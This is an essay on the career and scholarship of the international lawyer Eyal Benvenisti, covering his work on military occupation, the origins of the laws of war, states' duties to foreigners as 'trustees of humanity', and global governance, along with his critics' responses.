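# Eyal Benvenisti: career and work in international law

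## Legal education, the Yale doctorate and the law of occupation

Eyal Benvenisti, born in Jerusalem in 1959, is an Israeli scholar of international law. He became known for his studies of military occupation and later argued that states owe something to the foreigners their decisions affect. He held Cambridge's Whewell Professorship of International Law from January 2016 until 2024. The Institut de Droit International, a learned society, elected him in 2011. According to its profile page, *Eyal Benvenisti*, he now directs a research centre on risks to democracy at Tel Aviv University.

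International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another and, increasingly, in their treatment of individuals. States make most of it themselves, since there is no world parliament to enact it. They do so by treaty, which binds the states that join, or by custom, which arises when states follow a practice consistently and believe that the law requires it. The United Nations Security Council can also impose obligations in matters of peace and security. Because much depends on how one reads treaties and state practice, judges and governments consult scholars' books more than in most branches of domestic law, and a treatise can be influential.

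The International Court of Justice, in The Hague, is the UN's main court. Its fifteen judges issue binding judgments in disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. They also give UN bodies advisory opinions on legal questions, which are not binding but are hard for governments to ignore. The Court does not try individuals. It has often addressed occupation in advisory opinions, including those on South Africa's presence in Namibia in 1971 and Israel's wall in the West Bank in 2004. On 22 October 2025 it published another, on Israel's obligations regarding the presence and activities of the UN and other organizations, as the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point reported. South Africa's genocide case against Israel is a dispute between states. Benvenisti advised Israel at the preliminary stage of that case, according to the Katholische Akademie Berlin's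 *Episode 26 Eyal Benvenisti* (2025).

### Jerusalem and Yale

Benvenisti received his LL.B., the first degree in law, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1984. According to the *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) on Tel Aviv University's website, he clerked for Justice Ben-Porat of Israel's Supreme Court in 1983–84 and then spent a year on the Hebrew University's direct track to a doctorate, a programme for outstanding graduates. He completed his doctorate at Yale Law School instead, receiving an LL.M., a one-year master's degree, in 1988 and a J.S.D. in 1990.

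The J.S.D., or Doctor of the Science of Law, is Yale's research doctorate in law. Unlike the J.D., the degree with which American lawyers qualify, it is for people who already have a legal education and mostly want to teach. Michael Reisman supervised Benvenisti's dissertation, "Conflict of Laws and Belligerent Occupation: A Study in International and Comparative Law", which won Yale's Ambrose Gherini Prize for work in international law. Reisman belongs to the New Haven School, which studies law as a process of decision by people with power and interests. Benvenisti seems to have kept some of that outlook, as he habitually compares what occupying armies did with what the legal texts required of them.

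The dissertation's title joins two subjects that lawyers usually keep apart. Conflict of laws is the set of rules a court uses to choose which country's law governs a matter with ties to more than one. Belligerent occupation is occupation during a war. The two subjects meet when one state governs a territory while another remains its sovereign. Courts must then decide whose law determines who owns a house there, and how to treat the occupant's enactments after it has left.

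He returned to Jerusalem in 1990 and taught at the Hebrew University until 2002, when he moved to Tel Aviv. According to the Institute for International Law and Justice at New York University, he held the Hebrew University's Hersch Lauterpacht Chair in Public International Law throughout that time. Lauterpacht had been Whewell Professor, a post Benvenisti later held, and then a judge of the International Court of Justice. From 2000 to 2002, Benvenisti was also academic director of the Hebrew University's Minerva Center for Human Rights.

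In a 1992 article in the *Israel Law Review*, Benvenisti argued that human rights treaties apply in the territories that Israel had occupied since 1967. Some scholars disagreed, holding that the laws of war displace most peacetime human rights once fighting starts. Benvenisti's view later prevailed in international courts. The European Court of Human Rights applied its convention to Turkish-held northern Cyprus in 1995, and the International Court of Justice held in 2004 that the main UN human rights treaties apply in occupied territory. Israel and the United States continued to object. The dispute mattered because human rights treaties have courts and committees that can review an occupant's conduct, which the older law of occupation largely lacked.

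### How the law of occupation works

Occupation is effective control by one state's forces over territory that is not its own, without a transfer of sovereignty. Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, the rules on land warfare that states agreed in 1899 and revised in 1907, territory is occupied once a hostile army actually has authority over it. An invading column that passes through a village does not occupy it. Occupation does not require a battle. Germany took Bohemia and Moravia in March 1939 under threat of force, and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in enemy hands, covers occupations that meet no armed resistance. An occupant cannot escape its duties by denying that it is one or by ruling through a puppet government.

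An occupant that controls territory has a duty to govern it. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires the occupant to do what it can to restore and maintain public order and civil life, and to respect existing laws unless absolutely prevented. Article 64 of the Geneva Convention, which is more detailed, keeps local criminal law in place but allows the occupant to repeal or suspend provisions that threaten its security or obstruct the Convention. The occupant may also issue new rules that are essential to meet its obligations under the Convention, maintain orderly government, or protect its own forces and administration.

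Suppose a country's law lets every adult keep a rifle at home, and a foreign army occupies its northern province. The army's commander may ban private rifles there during the occupation, because armed households endanger his soldiers, the ban goes no further than that danger requires, and the old law revives when the army leaves. But the occupying state's parliament may not extend its whole firearms code to the province, even if the code would also ban the rifles. Doing so would treat the province as part of its own country, and the code would contain much that the soldiers' safety does not require.

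Cases are harder when a change would benefit the inhabitants. If the commander raises the minimum wage, a strict reader of Article 43 will object that nothing prevented him from keeping the old one, but a reader who starts from the Geneva Convention's emphasis on welfare may accept the increase, particularly if the occupation has lasted for years. The article *Applicability of Basic Law* (2013) argues that even applying a bill of rights, Israel's Basic Law: Human Dignity and Freedom, in the West Bank may put Israel in breach of its obligations as an occupant.

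An occupant may administer territory but not annex it, because force alone cannot transfer sovereignty. The ousted state keeps its title, and the foreign army may only manage the territory temporarily, until a peace settlement. Benvenisti and many earlier writers compare the occupant to a trustee, who looks after property for someone else's benefit and may not keep it. The rule was once weaker. Under the nineteenth-century doctrine of *debellatio*, an enemy state that had collapsed entirely lost its territory to the victor, and even without such a collapse, a peace treaty could transfer occupied land. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no acquisition of territory by threat or use of force shall count as legal, which also ruled out gaining occupied land through a peace treaty.

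Benvenisti emphasizes a change in the wording of Article 43. Governments first drafted the rule at the Brussels conference of 1874, where the draft gave authority to the "occupying State" until the delegates changed this to "the occupant". He takes the change to mean that the administration of an occupied territory must be separate from the occupying state's own government and directly accountable under international law. In his view, an occupant that admits its status and sets up a separate administration has given the first and best sign that it means to obey the rules.

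### The books on occupation

Benvenisti's first book, *Legal Dualism: The Absorption of the Occupied Territories into Israel*, is under ninety pages long. The Jerusalem Post published it in Israel in 1989, and Westview Press published it in the United States in 1990. According to its publisher, the book examines the methods by which Israel applied its own law to the territories and their inhabitants. The chapters cover these methods in turn. The military government made law by "security enactments". Israeli law reached the Jewish settlements, sometimes because Israel gave its legislation effect beyond its borders and sometimes because the military government absorbed Israeli rules into its own. The book's thesis, as its title indicates, is that two bodies of law came to operate in one territory, and that the territory was drifting into Israel without any act of annexation.

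A single Israeli statute that applies to settlers can fairly be defended on the ground that states routinely legislate for their citizens abroad. An Israeli who pays Israeli tax in a settlement, on this argument, no more annexes the land than an American who files a return from Paris. The defence becomes weaker as the statutes accumulate. In *Two Systems of Law* (2014), the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, which Benvenisti had chaired in 1995–96, wrote that Israeli law applied to settlers in the West Bank almost in its entirety, while their Palestinian neighbours lived mainly under a generally much stricter military system. The differences ranged from criminal procedure to planning permission. The association is a campaigning body, but its account of which law applies to whom describes the pattern that Benvenisti had traced twenty-five years earlier.

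*The International Law of Occupation*, which Princeton University Press published in 1993, extended Benvenisti's study from one occupant to the practice of many. In the second edition, he describes occupation as a trust whose main beneficiaries have changed. The Hague rules chiefly protected the ousted government and the elites behind it, and the occupant was expected to interfere little in daily life. As ideas of self-determination and human rights gained ground, the inhabitants became the main beneficiaries, while the occupant's powers grew to cover nearly everything a modern government regulates.

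Benvenisti also calls the idea of an impartial occupant "perhaps naïve". He found that occupants' social policies never conflicted with the outcomes they wanted for themselves. Occupants cited their duty to maintain civil life when they wanted to intervene, and the limits on their powers when they did not. The British cited those limits in Libya after the Second World War, when inhabitants begged for relief. All the major powers in that war failed to apply the Hague Regulations in most of the places they captured.

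Benvenisti argues that even if occupants bend the rules whenever the rules work against their interests, the law of occupation preserves the difference between holding a territory and owning it, and gives courts and other states a standard for judging the occupant. This defence is modest, and probably rightly so. It also explains a shift that he describes after 1945. Nineteenth-century generals wanted the status of occupant because it entitled them to obedience and supplies, but their successors avoid it because it now brings duties toward the population and a bad reputation.

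Oxford University Press published the second edition in 2012. It added chapters on the history of the concept, on the occupation of Iraq in 2003–04 and on territory under UN administration, with Kosovo as the main case, and it expanded the discussion of the West Bank and Gaza. It also considered whether an occupant must at some point leave. Benvenisti treats occupation as legally neutral in itself, but he accepts that an occupant who stays in bad faith, refusing to negotiate withdrawal in return for peace, abuses its powers and may make its presence unlawful. The International Court of Justice used related reasoning in July 2024, when it advised that Israel's sustained abuse of its position as an occupying power had made its presence in Palestinian territory unlawful. A third edition does not seem to have appeared. The Institut de Droit International lists it as forthcoming on a page recent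 enough to record a 2025 visiting post at Yale.

Benvenisti also wrote two shorter books in Hebrew with the legal scholar Eyal Zamir. The first (1993) covers land that Israelis had acquired before 1948 in the West Bank, Gaza and East Jerusalem, and the second (1998) covers private property in a future Israeli–Palestinian settlement. *Occupation in International Law* (2022), written with Eliav Lieblich of Tel Aviv University, is aimed at different readers from the treatise. The publisher describes it as an entry point to the subject, organised by principles and key rules, for states, academics, NGOs and "individuals under occupation" who want to challenge what is done to them. Where a rule permits more than one reading, Benvenisti and Lieblich point to the one that best fits the law's purpose. The Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's notice of the book (2022) presents the trustee principle,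 carried over from the treatise, as central to it.

Christopher Greenwood reviewed the first edition of the treatise in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1996, and Gregory Fox reviewed the second in the *European Journal of International Law* in 2013. A more searching challenge applies to the whole field, since rules for temporary government can make permanent government look orderly. *Rethinking the Regulation of Occupation in International Law*, a review of Aeyal Gross's book *The Writing on the Wall* published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in 2017, counts Benvenisti's treatise among the classic works. It then discusses a question that Gross drew from civil society, which is whether Israel has used the law of occupation so skilfully to prolong its rule that the law is now part of the problem.

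Benvenisti had anticipated some of this. In the second edition, he warns that human rights law, by treating the occupant much like an ordinary government, risks "normalizing" a regime that should stay suspect because it is foreign. He also cites Gross and the Finnish scholar Martti Koskenniemi on how courts' talk of balance can hide inequality between the parties. Benvenisti and Gross disagree less about the danger than about how much the distinction between occupation and annexation still matters. It may matter little to someone whose land lies under a settlement, but it decides the case when a court is asked to recognise the occupant's title.

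### Who the laws of war were for

The occupation books start from the Brussels text of 1874. *Monopolizing War* (Benvenisti and Lustig 2020), an article written with the legal historian Doreen Lustig of Tel Aviv University, examines why governments wrote such texts. It argues that governments wrote the rules to suit themselves, mainly to protect soldiers from civilians, especially those eager to fight on for the nation after their own government had given up. The article accepts that civil society pushed governments to act, but it departs from the familiar humanitarian account, in which private citizens such as Henry Dunant, whose campaign led to the Red Cross, shamed governments into restraining their armies.

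Part of the background came from Benvenisti's earlier article, *War Is Governance*, which described how the telegraph, the railways and the popular press brought news of the battlefield to European readers from the Crimean War onward, just as more of those readers were gaining a political voice. *Taming Democracy*, the 2017 draft of his new argument with Lustig, says that it rests on archival work and a close reading of conference protocols. The decisive events in its account are the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, in which French irregulars refused to accept surrender, and the Paris Commune that followed, when radicals seized the capital. Three years later governments met in Brussels and produced the first comprehensive text on the laws of war. On Benvenisti and Lustig's reading, the text left civilians exposed to the harms of war but carefully protected property and markets.

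Jochen von Bernstorff, an international lawyer at Tübingen, objected to the article in *Is IHL a Sham?* (2020). IHL is international humanitarian law, the modern name for the laws of war. He saw the article as part of a trend that reduces the history of international law to domestic politics. He argued that the Brussels text came out of many diverging interests, mostly military or diplomatic, and had little to do with rebellion at home. In his view, looking mainly at one or two great powers underrates the smaller states that combined against them. He found it odd that a thesis about fear of revolution gave so little weight to the law of civil war. He also credited the Brussels text with a clear rule protecting civilians.

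In their rejoinder, *Beyond the 'Sham' Critique and the Narrative of Humanitarianism*, Benvenisti and Lustig deny that they called the law a sham. A sham theory shows only that law served the strong and cannot explain why governments turned to international codification when they did, which was the question they set out to answer. Their argument about the protection of civilians is stronger than their critics'. The delegates at Brussels forbade the bombardment of undefended towns but rejected a rule that would have spared undefended neighbourhoods inside defended towns, where a great many civilians would be. Benvenisti and Lustig also have an answer on civil war. The codifiers agreed to leave it out, and the older rules on the subject declined as a result, which fits a project to strengthen governments.

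The two sides disagree about motive, and the evidence does not settle the matter. The rejoinder shows that governments wanted to control the drafting. Only state representatives sat at Brussels, the proceedings were meant to be secret, and the immediate precursor to the Russian invitation was a proposal on prisoners of war from a private French society with which Dunant was associated. None of this proves that governments feared their own citizens more than foreign armies. A Prussian general with snipers behind his lines had enough reason to want civilians disarmed, regardless of his views on socialists. Benvenisti's own treatise, published eight years earlier, had presented the Brussels negotiations largely as a dispute between states, in which Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland, which expected to be invaded, defended the citizen's right to resist and the likely invaders rejected it.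 Benvenisti and Lustig reply that relations between states and struggles within them shaped each other. That is plausible, though it makes their thesis harder to test.

Critics often accuse courts of acting undemocratically when judges read humanitarian limits into treaties that governments wrote. Benvenisti and Lustig argue that if those governments drafted the treaties to keep their own publics out, an interpretation that gives weight to the people they excluded may be more democratic than the text itself.

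## Tel Aviv University and the duties of states to outsiders

In 2002 Benvenisti became Anny and Paul Yanowicz Professor of Human Rights at Tel Aviv University. He also directed the university's Cegla Center for Interdisciplinary Research of the Law until 2005. The university's faculty profile, *Prof. Eyal Benvenisti*, dates the chair to 2002–2019, which overlaps with his first years at Cambridge. A later university profile with the same title dates his departure from the faculty to 2017.

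From 2003 he was also a global visiting professor at New York University (NYU) School of Law. He had already taught at Harvard in 1998–99 and at Columbia from 1999 to 2002. He also visited Michigan (2002), Harvard again (2004), Pennsylvania (2006), Toronto and Yale (2015). NYU probably mattered most to his writing, because George Downs, the political scientist with whom he wrote for a decade, taught there, as did several of the lawyers who developed global administrative law. This field applies requirements such as holding hearings, giving reasons and allowing review to bodies that govern beyond a single state.

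His books on occupation dealt with states that rule foreigners by force. From the mid-1990s he wrote increasingly about states that affect foreigners' lives without ruling them, for example by damming a river upstream.

### Rivers and the politics inside states

Two countries that share a river can usually both gain by agreeing how much water each may take, yet many never agree, or agree on terms that waste the water. In *Sharing Transboundary Resources* (2002), Benvenisti looks for the causes within each state, whereas the usual explanation treats each state as a single player that overuses the river for fear that its neighbour will.

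Suppose farmers in both countries irrigate with cheap, subsidised water. They are few and well organised, and each has a lot to lose from a higher price. The city-dwellers and taxpayers who bear the cost are many, but hardly any of them will campaign over a water tariff. Each government therefore brings its farmers' demands to the negotiation. The farmers on the two banks may have more in common with one another than with city-dwellers in their own countries, so the real conflict is between interest groups rather than between the two countries. Diplomacy tends to make this worse, since officials negotiate in private and parliament can only accept or reject the finished text.

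If that is right, a treaty between governments is not enough, because the governments may already represent the wrong people. Benvenisti's proposed remedy is joint institutions that publish information and let the wider public take part, along with legal norms that give negotiators a starting point. The theory works best where lobbies are free to organise, and explains less about rivers where one state is so much stronger than its neighbours that it can take what it wants.

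### Fragmentation and the courts

Fragmentation is the division of international law into many separate treaties, institutions and courts with no common hierarchy. In "The Empire's New Clothes", a 2007 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, Benvenisti and Downs argued that powerful states benefit from fragmentation and help to maintain it. Lawyers had mostly treated it as an accidental result of international law's growth. *Between Fragmentation and Democracy* (2017) collects and extends their joint work.

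They attribute four strategies to powerful states:

- They prefer many narrow agreements, each on one subject, to a few broad ones.
- They settle detailed terms at one-off or infrequent conferences, which leave weaker states little time to form alliances.
- They avoid creating international officials or judges with independent power to make policy, and where they cannot avoid it they keep the mandate tight.
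- They move to another forum when the existing one becomes too responsive to weaker states.

Intellectual property is an example of the last of these. In the 1980s the United States and its allies moved the subject from the UN's specialised agency, where developing countries could outvote them, to trade negotiations, where access to rich markets was at stake. Developing countries regained some ground in 2001, when the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declared that patent rules should not prevent governments from protecting public health. The United States then sought stricter patent rules in bilateral trade agreements.

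Narrow forums hurt weak states because they prevent bargains across subjects. A country that cares about cotton cannot trade its vote on fisheries for concessions on cotton if a different body deals with fish. Benvenisti adds, in a note to *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), that rich economies mostly want similar things while developing countries differ more among themselves, which makes them easier to divide. This does not prove that anyone designed the system, since health ministries, for example, set up health bodies because they know about health. The argument requires only that powerful states see the benefit of the system and resist efforts to fix it.

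Benvenisti and Downs expected some of the resistance to come from courts, including national ones. A court that is alone in reading the 1951 Refugee Convention generously may draw more asylum seekers to its country and provoke its own parliament. If courts in all the likely destinations read the treaty the same way, none of them runs that risk. Britain's House of Lords took this approach when it refused to let the government send asylum seekers on to France and Germany, which read the Convention more narrowly. It held that national judges must look for the treaty's "true autonomous and international meaning".

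Courts can cooperate in this way only if their judges are independent enough to rule against their own government. Judges in many of the weaker states that fragmentation harms most lack that independence. Courts also need a shared treaty or similar constitutional provisions, so that a foreign judgment is relevant to the case before them, and judges must be able to read one another's reasons. Finally, they must expect courts in comparable countries to rule the same way.

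### Sovereigns as trustees

Courts can hold governments accountable for what they do to foreigners only if governments owe foreigners a duty. Benvenisti set out to establish that duty in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, which the *American Journal of International Law* published in 2013. He had posted a first version under the same main title in 2011.

Benvenisti writes that a state was once like a large estate with rivers or deserts around it, but is now more like a small flat in a crowded high-rise that two hundred families share and none can leave. Every day, governments make decisions that shape the lives of foreigners, who have no vote and whose own governments often cannot help.

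He then offers three moral grounds for objecting to this. He summarised them in July 2013 in his opening post for the *AJIL Symposium*, an online debate on Opinio Juris about the article. The first is self-determination. Peoples govern themselves to control their own lives, but if each decides alone on matters that affect its neighbours, all lose some of that control. The second is the equal moral worth of individuals. A government that acts only for its citizens owes everyone else a reason for leaving them out. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps others off part of it must explain why. Benvenisti calls the three interrelated, but a reader who rejects common ownership of the earth could still accept the argument from self-determination.

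From each ground he concludes that sovereignty is a power held within a wider order that imposes duties as well as granting rights. He derives only what he calls minimal duties. A state must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes policy and must give those it affects a voice. It must accommodate them where it can do so without loss to itself, and in a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. These duties bind legislatures, ministries and courts, whether or not other states do the same.

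Suppose a state runs a dam just above its border and can release water by day or by night at the same cost, but the night releases flood a village downstream. On Benvenisti's account, the state must find out about the village, hear from its residents and switch to daytime releases. It may refuse if the switch would cause blackouts in its own cities, provided that it has listened and gives its reasons. The neighbouring state acquires no right to intervene. Benvenisti left aside larger questions about sharing burdens between rich and poor states.

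He also argued that existing law contains duties of this kind. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of a minefield in its waters. WTO rules require a state that restricts food exports to consider the food security of importing countries. Such a duty can be weak, however. The eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff held that a nation with plenty of grain ought to sell to one in need, but could judge for itself whether it was safe to do so.

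### The whaling case

Benvenisti tested the theory on a pending case at the International Court of Justice, where Australia had sued Japan in 2010 over its whaling. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research" on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Japan had run research programmes under that clause since the moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s. Its second Antarctic programme, which began in 2005, set yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

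Japan argued that neither the International Whaling Commission nor the Court could approve or disapprove its permits. Australia replied that Japan did not own the whales and had to show a scientific reason for killing them. In his response to the critics in the *AJIL Symposium*, Benvenisti agreed with the logic of Australia's case and went further, since he thinks states must account even for how they manage resources inside their own borders. But he left the final decision to Japan, which would have to produce its data and seriously consider the Commission's views. Outsiders who remained unconvinced could only say so. He called this an "imperfect" obligation, meaning one that no court enforces, and relied on public shaming to give it force.

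Shaming a state sometimes works. Benvenisti's article cites the World Heritage Committee, which can impose few sanctions but got Russia to move an oil pipeline away from Lake Baikal, mainly by embarrassing it, at an extra cost of a billion dollars.

The Court went further than he had asked. On 31 March 2014, it ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits fell outside the research clause, and it ordered Japan to revoke them, according to the ICJ's press release, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). It held that whether killing whales serves research cannot depend simply on the view of the state that issues the permit. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014*, the judges asked only whether the programme's design was reasonable in relation to Japan's scientific aims, and did not assess the merit of those aims. They found no evidence that Japan had studied whether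 non-lethal methods or a smaller catch would be enough.

By thirteen votes to three, the Court also found that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans to the Commission's scientists for review. Japan lost because the Court found its reasons inadequate, even though it had followed the consultation procedure. This fits Benvenisti's emphasis on justification, but it suggests that a duty to consult achieves little unless someone can examine the state's answer. The Court also based its ruling on the words of a treaty and did not need a theory of sovereignty. In 2019 Japan left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The duties Benvenisti proposes do not depend on a treaty, so they would still apply there, but Japan had by then excluded disputes over marine life from the Court's jurisdiction.

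### The critics

Jan Klabbers (2013), of the University of Helsinki, admired the article but thought it far too short. He wrote that a moral argument on this scale needs a book, and that Benvenisti had presented the legal evidence that suited him. Benvenisti had left out the 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had no duty under the instruments before it to consult the people living near a mill on a shared river. He had also treated good faith as a source of new duties, although the Court had said in 1988 that it only governs how states perform the duties they already have. Klabbers suggested a more modest claim, that some parts of international law are moving toward trusteeship while others are resistant to it.

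Benvenisti largely conceded this. He replied that he had meant the article to frame a research project, which would also study the contrary judgments. He did not answer the point about good faith.

Christopher McCrudden, of Queen's University Belfast (2013), objected to the foundations of Benvenisti's argument. His example was British politicians who defied the European Court of Human Rights over prisoners' right to vote, and so encouraged governments with much worse records to do the same. McCrudden agreed that Britain should care about this, but he did not think Benvenisti had shown why. He objected that Benvenisti never explained what makes people equal in moral worth, so readers could not tell how much follows from that equality. Benvenisti also seemed to him to claim, without historical evidence, that humanity had once handed out territory to states. McCrudden thought that self-interest,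 or Britain's promise when it joined the European Convention on Human Rights, would support the duty more simply.

Benvenisti answered that he relied on the inherent dignity recognised in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and "obviously not" on history. He argued that self-interest and promises cannot persuade a state to change its ways when it has no assurance that others will reciprocate. His answer is fair on self-interest but less satisfying on dignity, because governments that accept the Declaration still disagree about what dignity requires, which was McCrudden's point.

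McCrudden also denied that the duties were minimal, since they apply to every decision that might harm an outsider. He worried about weak states too, because if the duties are equal, Haiti owes them to the United States. Benvenisti accepted the first criticism and went further, saying that states must also account for failing to improve foreigners' lives, and that the duty extends to judges and to people who write think-tank reports. Think-tank writers fit badly in a theory about people who hold sovereign power. On weak states, he pointed to India's Supreme Court, which had just refused the drug company Novartis a patent and had cited parliament's wish to keep medicines affordable for poor people abroad. That shows a developing country helping others like it, but it does not reduce what Haiti owes. The WTO's rule on food exports is a better reply, because it exempts developing countries unless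 they are net exporters of the food in question.

Armin von Bogdandy and Dana Schmalz, of the Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg, argued in 2013 that Benvenisti should have been more ambitious. They thought he neglected international institutions, which can settle some matters better than states acting separately. They also thought his image of a high-rise made the residents look too much alike, when some have special voting rights and a mansion out of town. They proposed that the meaning of a state's sovereignty should vary with its constitution, and objected that he wrote of "humanity" as if it were a person who could assign powers.

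He replied that "humanity" was shorthand for all human beings. He welcomed stronger institutions but feared a political union that nobody could leave, and he asked what such a body would owe to people outside it, as the European Union might owe something to non-Europeans. He did not take up the proposal that sovereignty should vary by constitution. That proposal would help a country with a constitution open to the world do more, but it might also excuse a powerful state that lacks one.

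### The GlobalTrust project

Benvenisti directed GlobalTrust, the research project he had promised his critics, at Tel Aviv. The Israel Science Foundation funded its first phase, from 2010 to 2013, and a European Research Council Advanced Grant, a large award for established researchers, funded the second, from 2013 to 2018. The project examined the history and morality of trusteeship, what states owe outsiders in fields from trade to refugee law, and which courts or other bodies may legitimately review them. Its final report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, is titled *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* and lists among the results *Community Interests Across International Law* (2018), which Benvenisti edited with Georg Nolte. Late in the project, the team also studied cyber threats and artificial intelligence in government and war, and Benvenisti published an article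 on new technology in 2018.

Benvenisti and Sivan Shlomo Agon of Bar-Ilan University examined WTO rulings in *The Law of Strangers* (2017) and found that regard for outsiders had played a significant role in WTO dispute settlement since 1995. This is better evidence than the scattered cases of 2013, though it comes from an organization whose members have agreed to let judges examine their trade policies.

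The sharpest criticism of the word "trustee" came from a conference that Benvenisti convened. Colonial powers had called themselves trustees. At the Berlin conference of 1885 they divided Africa while professing concern for the welfare of its inhabitants, and the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice asked whether that past had permanently discredited the term. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), Benvenisti defends the term because of its history. He argues that people demand accounts from a trustee because they cannot be sure of the trustee's motives, and that a gentler word such as "stewardship" would hide the risk of abuse. He also notes that Gandhi used the term in arguing that the rich hold their wealth for the poor. Benvenisti's defence works as long as outsiders can demand accounts from their trustees, which colonial subjects could not do.

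The American philosopher David Luban builds on the theory in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* (2018) to argue that states share a responsibility to humanity to reduce threats to peace. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" to describe present generations and required states to give due regard to the interests of future ones, as Jannika Jahn and Nele Suchantke explain in Völkerrechtsblog's *From Carbon Sovereignty to Trusteeship of the Climate Commons* (2025). Benvenisti's claim is broader because it also concerns foreigners alive now. In *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), he argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects, and that the theory can settle when states' obligations over greenhouse gas emissions arise, a question the Court left open.

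### Global governance and the World Health Organization

Benvenisti uses the term "global governance" for regulation by international organizations, informal networks of officials and private bodies. Like states, they make decisions that affect people who had no say in them. He lectured on the subject at the Hague Academy of International Law in 2013 and published the course the next year as *The Law of Global Governance*. In the book, he argues that all three should meet the standards that domestic courts impose on government agencies, by letting affected people take part, keeping decision-makers impartial, giving reasons and submitting to review.

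The standard example for formal organizations is the UN Security Council's list of suspected supporters of terrorism, whose assets every state had to freeze. The Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, without giving him a hearing or letting him see the evidence. In 2008 the European Union's top court struck down the EU measure that froze his funds, and the Security Council later appointed an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list.

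Informal networks are harder to hold accountable. The Basel Committee, where central bankers and supervisors agree how much capital banks should hold, was not created by treaty and issues no binding rules, yet governments around the world adopt its standards. Private bodies write food-safety rules that a farmer must meet to sell to a supermarket abroad. Such bodies can say that nobody has to follow their rules. Benvenisti argues that accountability should depend on the power a body exercises in practice. A sceptic may reply that hearings and published reasons can make an unfair institution look respectable without changing who controls it. Critics had made a similar point about the law of occupation.

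The *American Journal of International Law* published a review of *The Law of Global Governance* (2016) by David Malone, then rector of the United Nations University and a former Canadian ambassador to the UN. Malone considers the book partly through the Security Council and the *Kadi* case. He also welcomes the new Asian Society of International Law, some of whose members hold values that differ from Western ones, and calls for more dialogue with them. This is relevant because the book draws heavily on the administrative law of Western democracies.

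Benvenisti's work on global governance mostly concerns bodies whose power is too little restrained, but his article on Covid-19, *The WHO—Destined to Fail?* (2020), concerns one with too little power. He argues that governments built the World Health Organization (WHO) to solve coordination problems, when much of global health is a problem of cooperation. In a coordination problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, everyone wants a common rule and gains by keeping it, whereas in a cooperation problem each party does better by cheating. A government that reports an outbreak early helps the world but may lose its tourists and export markets within days, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. Other governments have a reason to close their borders more tightly than the disease warrants, and when they do, the next government with an outbreak has even less reason to report it.

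Cooperation of that kind needs an authority that can find out what a government would rather hide. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO acted as though it had some of this authority, warning against travel to affected places. It added Toronto to the list on 23 April and removed it six days later, after Canada protested at the highest level. In 2005 the WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, the treaty rules on outbreaks. The WHO may now use reports from unofficial sources, but it must first consult the state concerned and try to verify the reports with that state. Its director-general must also consult the state before declaring an emergency. Other states may impose stricter travel measures than the WHO advises.

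Benvenisti concludes that the WHO needs intrusive powers. He diagnoses the problem convincingly, but his remedy depends on governments agreeing to inspections that they refused in 2005. If the WHO gained these powers, it would also need the kind of restraints he proposed in *The Law of Global Governance*. The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 states that nothing in it allows the organization to direct national laws or require travel bans or lockdowns.

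## The Whewell chair, the Lauterpacht Centre and decisions by algorithm

William Whewell, a Cambridge scientist and moral philosopher, provided for a professorship of international law in his will. The professor was to look for ways to reduce the causes of war and "finally to extinguish war between nations". Cambridge dates the chair to 1867, the year after Whewell's death. The barrister and politician William Harcourt became its first holder in 1869.

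The Whewell chair became one of the best known in international law. Lassa Oppenheim, who held it from 1908, wrote a treatise that lawyers used for generations. Four holders became judges of the International Court of Justice: Arnold McNair, Hersch Lauterpacht, Robert Jennings and James Crawford.

Crawford gave up the chair in 2014 and joined the Court in February 2015. Cambridge elected Benvenisti to succeed him later that year, and the Cambridge Faculty of Law announced that he would start in January 2016. A Tel Aviv University profile dates the end of his service there to 2017, after the Cambridge appointment.

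He retired from the chair on 30 September 2024. That August, the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law (2024) announced that Jan Klabbers, one of the 2013 critics of Benvenisti's article on trusteeship, would succeed him. Klabbers was to start on 1 October 2025, which left the chair empty for a year.

### The Lauterpacht Centre

Elihu Lauterpacht, Hersch's son, founded Cambridge's research centre in international law in 1983. The Centre belongs to the Faculty of Law but does not formally teach or supervise Cambridge students. According to the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's *Annual Report 2023-2024*, it holds seminars and lectures (including one every Friday in term), keeps a library, publishes research materials and hosts visiting scholars. Some of its fellows also practise law, and several former directors have argued cases before international courts.

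The Whewell Professor does not automatically run the Centre. Marc Weller directed it from 2010 to 2015, and Crawford held the chair for most of that time. Benvenisti took on both jobs in January 2016, according to the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's *Past Directors* page. He gave up the directorship on 31 December 2023, nine months before he left the chair, and Sandesh Sivakumaran, another Cambridge professor of international law, succeeded him.

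*Lauterpacht Centre News* (2024) describes two of the Centre's ventures from those years. In 2019 the Centre and the Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg set up a prize for mid-career scholars of international law, which they award every two years. The 2023 prize went to Emily Crawford of the University of Sydney for work on the laws of war. Benvenisti also started a series of public lectures in London with Patricio Grané Labat, a partner of the Centre. In November 2023 the law firm Arnold & Porter co-hosted the fourth lecture, in which Daniel Bethlehem, a former director of the Centre, asked what the international legal system should look like in 2100.

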